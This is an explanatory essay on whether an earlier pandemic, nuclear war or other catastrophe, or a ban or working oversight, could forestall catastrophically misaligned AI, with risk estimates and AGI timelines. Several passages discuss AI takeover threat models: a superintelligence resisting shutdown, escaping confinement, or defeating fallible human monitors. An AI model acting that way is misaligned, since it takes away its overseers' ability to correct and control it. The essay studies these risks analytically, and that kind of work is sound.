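# Could unfriendly AI be forestalled by an earlier catastrophe, or by forces that stop every dangerous system?

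## What would have to happen for unfriendly AI never to arrive, or never to succeed?

Unfriendly AI is AI that can act on a large scale and has goals that conflict with human survival or human control of the future. Recent papers more often call it catastrophically misaligned AI. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years that people may build such a system and not survive it. Most of their arguments assume that no other disaster comes first and that nothing restrains the system once it exists.

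Either assumption could be false. Some other technology, for instance an engineered pathogen, could kill or cripple humanity before AI becomes dangerous. Or something could stop every dangerous AI, whether a limit on what engineers can build, a ban, a working off switch or the resistance of rival AIs. (AI could also turn out safe because its goals are good. That is a separate way out, and it matters for the other two only at a few points.)

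### From self-improvement to catastrophe

The usual argument starts from self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own capability, or builds a more capable successor, by changing code, training or hardware. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work would therefore also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

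David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this reasoning into premises. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds that human by as much as the human exceeds a mouse. The premises are then:

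1. People will create AI before long, which Chalmers reads as within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

Each premise carries the rider "absent defeaters", on which more below.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers could in time emulate it. The second is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument that intelligence may have evolved by extraordinary luck, and that only planets where it did evolve have anyone to make the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to rely mainly on emulation.

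The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI can be extended to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably can, because whoever has a learning algorithm that yields human-level AI can then improve the algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction lacks this property, since improving the act of conception does not produce more intelligent children.

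The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and in particular on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can build a successor that is smarter by at least some fixed amount, and a finite number of steps reaches superintelligence. If it fails, the process can stall before that point. For example, if the first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

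The argument must also show that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Chalmers expects disaster if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values at any point in the sequence, even if it isn't hostile. He thinks humans could not expect to survive in the long run if a system valued scientific progress but was neutral on human existence.

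### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would shrink to "there will be superintelligence unless there isn't".

A defeater leaves a capacity in place but unused, so a limit on what anyone can build does not count as one. Chalmers treats such limits separately, as structural or correlation obstacles. Structural obstacles concern whether intelligence can keep increasing. Human intelligence may lie near a ceiling, or below the point from which people can build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish as in the sum above. Correlation obstacles arise when a machine keeps getting better at programming without getting better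 at science, persuasion or war.

Two kinds of obstacle could keep people or AI systems from building more advanced AI even when they are able to. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, chiefly disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers says he cannot rule out that a global war or nanotechnology accident will halt technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives, or that artificial systems will themselves cause such a disaster. He worries less about resources, since foreseeable energy supplies should last many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build AI or a desire to prevent it. People may lose interest in building AI as it gets close, or some may use legal, financial or military means to stop the rest. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because successors would not serve their interests.

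He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely than disasters, and finds it far from obvious that any defeater will occur. On active prevention, he reports that the cadets and staff he spoke to at the West Point military academy agreed that the United States would not try to block AI+, because doing so would only raise the chance that a foreign power developed it first.

Chalmers holds that the study of AI cannot by itself rule out disasters that would prevent an intelligence explosion, and he leaves their probability to others. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might finish humanity off first, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and kept to his conditional conclusion. That is fair enough as philosophy, but a conclusion that holds absent defeaters gives no probability of an AI catastrophe until someone has estimated how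 likely the defeaters are.

### Four survival stories, and an ending they leave out

Fifteen years later, in *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne started instead from the case for doom, which they reduced to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then asked how humanity might survive, because they think people who dismiss the danger should explain what will save them. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival, and the time frame is a few thousand years. In their sense, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems merely hold political control.

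Two of their stories break the first premise. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. They object that recent progress has been fast and that the field has talent and money behind it. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. But no single competitor can stop the race to develop AI, and every competitor profits from staying in it.

In the other two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful but does not destroy humanity. In the alignment story, the systems' own goals keep them from doing so. Those goals need not be benevolent, since an AI absorbed in abstruse mathematics would also be safe, but competition for scarce resources and human attempts at control both push towards conflict. In the oversight story, some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues object that most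 safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human monitor or a switch, and that small risks add up over thousands of years. They treat the four stories as successive layers of protection and multiply the probabilities that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed.

Alignment is the story with the most defenders. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown that very powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people. He points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and mostly do not destroy one another. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant much of this but note that peace between states relies on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable power, and humans could hardly deter a superintelligence.

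One objection to relying on a technical plateau is that superintelligence may not be necessary for catastrophe. If AI developers reach roughly human-level systems and then place millions of them in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, strategic competition between those systems and humans could end in destruction without any intelligence explosion. The literature calls this "supernumerosity". A stall in self-improvement would therefore protect humanity only if it came early enough.

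The list may be incomplete. The philosophers mention some odd possibilities, including rescue by God or by aliens, unending good luck, a merger of humans with machines, and a stand-off in which hostile AIs check one another. They first classed the stand-off as a form of oversight. After the philosopher Leonard Dung pressed them on worlds with many superhuman AIs, where well-disposed systems might restrain the others, they accepted "multipolar" survival as a fifth story. They also accepted his wider point that any route to survival they have overlooked makes their estimate of doom too high, though they doubt it is too high by much.

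The more important gap here is that the first premise also fails in a world that a pandemic empties before anyone builds powerful AI. That world satisfies "AI never becomes extremely powerful", but nobody survives in it. *AI Survival Stories* addresses this in a footnote and in a complication near the end, where it tells readers to subtract the probability of destruction by other means from the probabilities of the survival stories, but leaves the adjustment to them. The adjustment can matter. If a forecaster gives 30 per cent to AI never becoming powerful, and a third of that rests on pandemics and wars that leave nobody alive, the probability of surviving because AI plateaus is 20 per cent. In the replies, Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a nuclear conflict that the United States and China fall into while racing to build AI that neither ever completes. They explain that they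 set out to classify the ways of surviving AI, not all the ways of failing to survive.

Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, doubts that even a genuine plateau would end the danger. She borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which strike all at once, and accumulative risks, which build up as interconnected systems lose resilience. She compares the second kind to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. If institutions everywhere came to depend on AI, even AI far too weak to seize power might leave them so fragile that a later shock brought them down. The three philosophers answer that if weak AIs led to extinction over some centuries, then by their definition the AIs had been powerful enough after all, and no technical plateau had occurred. This answer preserves their definition, but it also means that nobody could establish a technical plateau just by observing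 that AI had stopped improving.

### Earlier catastrophe and universal stop

Two outcomes would keep unfriendly AI from destroying humanity even if nobody gave an AI good goals. One is an earlier catastrophe, in which another technology destroys or cripples civilisation before advanced AI exists. That technology could be a pathogen that people design with an AI's help, as long as no AI is pursuing goals of its own. The other is a universal stop, in which something reliably blocks every dangerous AI. The two classifications overlap with these outcomes as follows.

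| What happens | In Chalmers's terms | In Cappelen and colleagues' terms | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another technology causes extinction before AGI | Situational defeater | No story | No |
| A catastrophe delays AI | Situational defeater | No story | Yes, and the danger can return |
| AI stalls below the dangerous level | Structural or correlation obstacle, or lack of resources | Technical plateau | Yes |
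| People give up building it or forbid it | Motivational defeater | Cultural plateau | Yes, while the restraint lasts |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | No term | Oversight | Yes, while it keeps working |
| Other AIs hold dangerous systems in check | Motivational defeater, if they block successors | Multipolar survival | Yes, while the balance lasts |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A setback is a catastrophe that people survive but that delays AI by years, decades or centuries. Chalmers's example of a disaster, a nuclear war that greatly reduces technological capacity, appears to be a setback. The survivors may rebuild the industries that make AI possible, and then the argument applies to them too.

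Preventing an AI from being built and stopping one that is running are also different tasks, and governments could be good at one and hopeless at the other. A ban has to control people, money and computer chips, none of which is smarter than the people enforcing it, while a shutdown has to work on a system that may understand the switch and have reasons to resist. Chalmers thinks it is almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wants to get out, although he thinks the prospects are better for the early stages of AI and AI+.

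Stopping one dangerous AI may not prevent others from being built. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent systems that leave Earth at once and harm nobody. AI companies would then go back to work on systems they could use. The same could easily happen after a hostile AI was switched off, since the researchers, chips and published methods would remain. According to Chalmers, the order in which systems arrive could also matter. A single AI+ that greatly values creating more capable successors might make an intelligence explosion inevitable if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to block it if it came later.

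An earlier catastrophe, unlike a universal stop, lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe only by putting another catastrophe in its place. Suppose unfriendly AI would otherwise destroy humanity with probability 20 per cent, and add a 10 per cent chance that a pathogen causes extinction first. The probability of destruction by AI falls to 18 per cent, because humanity survives the pathogen in only nine futures out of ten. But the probability of destruction by one or the other rises to 28 per cent. A ban that worked in one future out of ten would also lower the probability of destruction by AI to 18 per cent, and the total would be 18 per cent too, because the ban adds no other risk of extinction.

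How likely an earlier catastrophe is depends partly on how long AI takes to arrive. The background hazard, *h*, is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe from any cause other than AI, given that none has happened yet. If *h* were constant at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 1 per cent within ten years and about 26 per cent within three centuries. Over the centuries that Chalmers allowed for his first premise, even a small *h* would add up to a substantial risk. If AGI is only a decade or two away, *h* has to be much larger to produce the same risk.

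## Which other technologies could destroy humanity, and how likely is each?

Natural disasters contribute very little to the background hazard *h*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave asteroids and comets one chance in a million of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and supervolcanoes one in 10,000. Nearly all the rest of *h* comes from technology, and published estimates of those risks differ by factors of ten, a hundred and occasionally more.

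Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. The largest forecasting exercise on the subject counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. By that definition, all but one in 1.6 million of today's roughly 8 billion people would have to die, including those on remote islands and at polar stations. Several technologies could plausibly kill hundreds of millions, but it is less clear that any could kill the last few thousand people or leave them unable to recover.

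### The published estimates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Ord's figures, from his 2020 book, are his own judgement. Aird (2020) collected both sets in a database, along with many others, and warned that the estimates are probably not independent, since the people who made them had often read and talked to one another. In 2024 Ord re-examined the largest risks in *The Precipice Revisited* to see which had grown.

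The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, and had them argue in teams. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall median forecasts. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, gives the medians for nuclear weapons and AI, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, gives those for biological risks. The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge, but on most risks they did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported.

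The institute has since run narrower surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) covers nuclear war, and *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute) covers human-caused epidemics. Both concern disasters far smaller than extinction.

| Source | Who gave the figures | What counts, and by when | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | Other technologies | AI | All causes |
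|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants (medians) | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 1% | Nanotechnology: weapons 5%, accident 0.5% | 5% | 19% |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 | Climate change 1 in 1,000; other known technologies 1 in 50; unforeseen ones 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Ord, later review | Ord alone | Change since the book | Mixed | Up | Climate change down | – | – |
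| Tournament, 2022: experts | Specialists in each risk; all experts for the total (medians) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 1% | 0.55% | – | 3% | 6% |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | 89 at the start, fewer by the end (medians) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.074% | – | 0.38% | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues | 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (medians) | At least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | – | 5% and 1% | – | – | – |
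| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts (median) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in the year 2028 | 0.3% | – | – | – | – |

### Engineered pathogens

For a pandemic to cause extinction, somebody would first have to build or modify a pathogen that spread easily and killed almost everyone it infected. The pathogen would then have to escape by accident or be released in an attack, and spread worldwide before anyone contained it. Finally, vaccines, drugs and quarantine would have to fail everywhere, including on islands that could close their ports. The first step is doubtful, because a disease that kills quickly gives its victims less time to infect others. The last is even more doubtful, because a single country that kept the disease out would be enough to prevent extinction. Even in parts of Mexico and Central America where epidemics and conquest killed perhaps nine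 in ten people in the sixteenth century, the population survived.

The tournament's two groups disagreed mainly about that last step. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.8 per cent that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.01 per cent that one would cause extinction, which implies that one such pandemic in eighty would kill everyone. Biorisk experts gave 3 per cent and 1 per cent, which implies one in three. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is too wide for a better method to close.

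Neither ratio is well supported. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions that the experts do not represent their field. The organisers kept the extinction questions out of the team debates because they feared that discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Forecasters therefore gave numbers on pathogens without reasons, and nobody had to defend either one in eighty or one in three.

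The forecasters did give reasons on less sensitive questions. Most teams started from history, in which a disease has killed more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years about once every three centuries. That rate implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance of another such disease by 2100, and most forecasters went lower because medicine has improved. They had almost no historical data on deliberate attacks. Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War is the main modern case of mass killing with such weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a state would want a weapon it could not aim. Others replied that as the technology gets cheaper, more people will be able to use it, and some may want to kill indiscriminately.

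The experts' total was far higher than the superforecasters', but the two groups' estimates were fairly close for particular routes, such as laboratory escapes and biological attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1 per cent is a forecast about unfriendly AI and does not belong in *h*.

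Ord was impressed that several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when the fastest earlier vaccine had taken ten. He was dismayed that governments then spent so little on defence against the next pandemic, and that research which makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before. He puts more hope in better air filtration and in routine genetic sequencing of samples from patients and waste water, because both work against diseases nobody has seen yet.

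### How much does AI add to biological risk?

If AI systems can teach beginners what only trained virologists used to know, many more people could attempt an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert raised their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this well before 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

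Taken literally, this means the experts should then have multiplied their estimate by five. But a written test does not show whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

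Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models often gave wrong sequences and named the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

However, the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On this evidence, mid-2025 models helped beginners somewhat but did not give them the skills of a virologist.

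AI companies had to decide on safeguards before these results existed. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter biological safeguards to their newest systems as a precaution. They explained in system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks, that they could no longer confidently rule out a model taking a novice all the way to a weapon, though neither claimed to have shown that its model could do so.

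Forecasters had expected the models to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome, and the median guess for the AI group was a success rate of 27 per cent. Virologists guessed 40 per cent and superforecasters 16 per cent. After hearing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to about 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied the success rate by five.

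AI has helped more with biology done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly nine in ten participants said the safeguards gave them little trouble. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds small or no effects in early studies of attack planning, mixed results in the laboratory and large gains in digital analysis. It also cites tests in which AI agents beat the median human expert at several design and automation tasks. Specialised biological design tools have advanced more slowly, and experts in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) described the period as continued refinement.

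The difficulty of laboratory work still gives some protection, but less as models and laboratory automation improve. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates, from historical cases and expert judgement, that if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Safeguards could undo much of such an increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

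None of these figures can simply be added to *h*. Extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and AI that helps a beginner copy a known virus does not necessarily help anyone invent one that could kill everybody.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each kind. A mirror-image bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism might be uniquely dangerous. Immune systems might barely detect it, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not easily infect or eat it. If it escaped, it could spread through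 soil and water and infect people, animals and crops.

This route is troubling because it might reach isolated populations that a normal pandemic wouldn't. Turning ships away can't so easily protect an island from a microbe that lives in the environment and destroys its harvests.

However, nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and her co-authors thought it would take at least another decade. One might also fail to thrive outside a laboratory, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. They inferred the danger from biochemistry, and nobody can test that inference directly without creating the danger. They recommended that scientists not build such organisms at all. Preventing their creation looks feasible, because it would take a long, expensive and conspicuous research programme, and several of the scientists who might have led one signed the warning.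 Ord's list has no entry for mirror life, and the tournament covered engineered pathogens only as a general category.

### Nuclear war

The explosions of an all-out nuclear war would kill an enormous number of people in the first days, but nowhere near everyone. The usual argument that such a war could cause extinction is that soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail and famine to spread to countries that no bomb had hit. Climate scientists disagree about how much soot would rise that high. Even on the more pessimistic estimates, extinction would require the cold to starve everyone, including people in the southern hemisphere who can fish or farm in a colder climate. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, and he has not found a convincing account of how it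 would permanently end civilisation either.

A large nuclear war is much more likely than that. Williams and colleagues asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median answers were 5 per cent from experts, 1 per cent from superforecasters and 10 per cent from the American public. The median participant thought open conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. The experts believed six fairly modest policies, including a secure crisis line between all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk, but they gave the crisis line only a 15 per cent chance of adoption.

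Experts have been more pessimistic in the past. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. This proves little, since an attack was unlikely even at those odds, but it is a reason not to treat expert medians as measurements.

In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4 per cent. The experts' median for extinction was 0.55 per cent, which implies that about one such war in fifteen would kill everyone. The superforecasters' median implies about one in fifty. Ord's estimate for the century is much lower than the experts', at one in 1,000, even though it includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

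Ord's low figure depends partly on there being far fewer warheads than at the peak in 1986, so larger arsenals could change it. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, while promising to keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so any later cap depends on a new agreement or voluntary restraint. Writing while the treaty was still in force, Ord thought that stockpiles would most likely grow. He also noted that funding for independent work on arms control collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of it, withdrew. The effect of a much larger arsenal on the chance of extinction is harder to estimate than its effect on the number of dead.

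### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom with machines too small to see. Its advocates in the 1980s hoped it would make manufacturing very cheap, but they also saw two dangers. A state or terrorist group could mass-produce new kinds of weapon faster than anyone could defend against them, or machines that copied themselves could escape and consume living things as raw material, a scenario popularly called "grey goo".

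Both depend on a general-purpose machine that can assemble almost anything, including itself, and nobody has built one. Living cells are the only existing molecular machines that reproduce, and evolution has had billions of years to refine them.

Participants in the 2008 survey gave nanotechnology weapons a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI. By July 2023, according to Mandel, users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought that if a global catastrophe occurred, there was a 3 per cent chance that nanotechnology would be the cause and a 41 per cent chance that AI would be. The two groups answered different questions, and no experiment had settled the matter in between. The estimates probably diverged because AI advanced quickly and nanotechnology did not. This makes the 2008 figures less credible, since they may have reflected what people were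 discussing as much as what was probable.

### Climate change and geoengineering

Global warming could in principle cause extinction if emissions stayed very high, the climate proved unusually sensitive to them, and the heat made farming impossible nearly everywhere. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because even extreme warming would leave some high-latitude regions cool enough for people to live and farm.

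The earlier conditions have also become less likely. Ord notes that the world is no longer close to the highest standard emissions scenario, on which many of the direst predictions relied. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and they now think there is a 95 per cent chance that it is below 5°C. Most of the extinction risk lay in these extreme cases. Climate change may matter more by worsening other dangers. Aird reports Ord's rough guess that a century without climate change would have 0.1 to 1 percentage points less total existential risk, mostly because governments would have fewer quarrels and more attention to spare.

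Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a separate hazard. If countries used aircraft to spread sunlight-reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere for decades while carbon dioxide kept rising, and then stopped abruptly, the suppressed warming would return within years. But anyone still able to fly the aircraft would have a strong reason to start again. The sudden warming would therefore probably destroy humanity only if another disaster, such as a war or a pandemic, stopped the programme and prevented it from restarting.

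### Technologies nobody has imagined yet

A list of dangers drawn up in 1930 would not have included nuclear weapons. With such cases in mind, Ord assigned a one in 30 chance to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen. He assigned another one in 50 to known technologies without an entry of their own, including nanotechnology. His figures for everything except AI combine to just under 9 per cent for the century, and about three-fifths of that comes from these two entries. It is reasonable to assign some probability to unforeseen risks. Mirror life, for example, went from an obscure danger to one discussed in *Science* within a few years of his book. But nobody can check whether the chance for unforeseen risks should be one in 30 or one in 300, because there is no mechanism to examine.

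Some writers have tried to do without a mechanism. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, suppose that each of *n* groups with access to a dangerous technology has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within *T* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

With 100 groups and a *p* of one in 100,000, the chance reaches 10 per cent after about a century. If equipment becomes cheaper and the number of groups doubles every two years, it passes 10 per cent in ten or eleven years and 95 per cent in about twenty. Making *p* ten times smaller delays these dates by less than seven years. Shovelain and Turchin conclude that most of the danger may fall within a single decade, which could begin as early as the 2020s.

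The paper is a rough draft that still contains its authors' queries about the equations. Its striking result comes almost entirely from the doubling. The model holds *p* fixed while access spreads from a few laboratories to a great many, and it leaves out defences, which improve with the same technology. Still, it shows that if access grows exponentially, a low estimate of the danger from each user will not be reassuring for long.

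### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the tournament counted only a fall below 5,000 people. But this difference matters less than one might expect. On engineered pathogens, Ord's figure is about three times that of the tournament's biorisk experts, while those experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of a hundred despite using the same definition.

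A larger part of the disagreement comes from how people reason. Someone who starts from base rates arrives at a very small probability, because no engineered pathogen has ever caused a global pandemic and humanity has survived every disease so far. Someone who starts from mechanisms asks what a skilled group could do in 2060 with cheaper equipment and better software. Base rates give no warning of a new danger, but people who reason from mechanisms have few ways to rule out a frightening scenario that would fail at some practical step.

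The estimates also depend on who gives them. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe, or who join a tournament through organisations devoted to existential risk, were probably worried already. Superforecasters' accuracy has been measured, but only on questions that resolve within months or a few years. More recently, they predicted the result of the laboratory trial much more accurately than virologists did, but experts and superforecasters both expected AI to take years longer than it did to match a strong team of virologists on a test. Cautious forecasts are more accurate when a technology disappoints than when it advances suddenly.

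Critics of Ord's figures mostly say they are too high. Aird lists a response by James Fodor, who put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic over the next hundred years at 0.0002 per cent, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Fodor's case for so low a number multiplies several doubts together. A pathogen capable of killing everyone may be biologically impossible, or possible but beyond anyone's skill to make. Very few groups want to kill indiscriminately, and those that do would struggle to develop such a weapon in secret. Far more scientists work on curing diseases than on causing them, so new methods should help defence at least as much as attack.

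One reply is that the doubts are not independent. If engineers can design pathogens freely, several of the obstacles weaken together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the risk. Ord argues that hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe, but that as more people become able to, the chance that one of them wants to grows. He asked readers to treat his figures as showing only the right order of magnitude, and Fodor likewise warned against taking his own estimate very seriously. The critics' strongest objection seems to be the one about defence, which the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines supports. The objection that few people want such a weapon is weaker, because a catastrophe could also start by accident.

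Ord's total for causes other than AI works out to a risk of about 0.09 per cent a year. Subtracting the superforecasters' median for AI from their median for all causes gives a rough estimate of 0.6 per cent by 2100, or a little under 0.01 per cent a year. The same calculation for the tournament's experts gives about 0.04 per cent a year.

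## How likely is it that one of them strikes before AGI?

A catastrophe from another technology can forestall unfriendly AI only if it happens before AGI arrives. Whether it does depends on how probable each is in any given year. Setbacks do not settle which comes first, and the calculations below leave them out, with one exception.

### The race model

Let *h*(*t*) be the background hazard at time *t* and *a*(*t*) the yearly hazard of AGI's arrival, each given that neither event has happened yet. For the catastrophe to win during a short interval d*t*, both events must have held off until then, and the catastrophe must then occur. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that neither has happened by time *t*, the probability of a win in that interval is *h*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*. Adding up all the intervals gives

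P(catastrophe first) = ∫ *h*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to infinity,

where *S*(*t*) is *e* raised to minus the sum of both hazards accumulated up to *t*. If the hazards are constant, *S*(*t*) = *e*^(−(*h*+*a*)*t*), and the integral reduces to

*h* / (*h* + *a*).

If the yearly hazard is 0.1 per cent for a catastrophe and 9.9 per cent for AGI, for example, the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of coming first.

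If AGI were instead certain to arrive after exactly *T* years, the probability would be 1 − *e*^(−*hT*), or about *hT* when *h* is small. More generally, for small *h*, the probability is roughly *h* times the average wait for AGI. The average can be much longer than the median because AGI takes a very long time in some futures, and those futures account for most of the probability that the catastrophe comes first. With a constant *a*, the average is 1.44 times the median.

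### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. One of the two questions Metaculus puts to its users is about "weakly general" AI, a much lower bar than AGI as defined here. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system would have to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, including the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam and a long video game, and explain how it does them. In June 2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028, and Metaculus listings from July differ by almost a year.

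The other Metaculus question is more demanding. As Longterm Wiki describes it, the system must pass a hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032, about six years away. That may be too late an estimate of when AI becomes dangerous, since an AI could be dangerous without being able to build a model car.

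The crowd's record is a reason to treat its forecasts with caution. The Decoder reports that in early 2020 the crowd's forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. It later moved to October 2042 and, a year after that, to January 2026, which has now passed with the question still open. The forecast for the harder question was around the middle of 2030 when OpenAI's GPT-4o was current, and it has since moved more than two years later.

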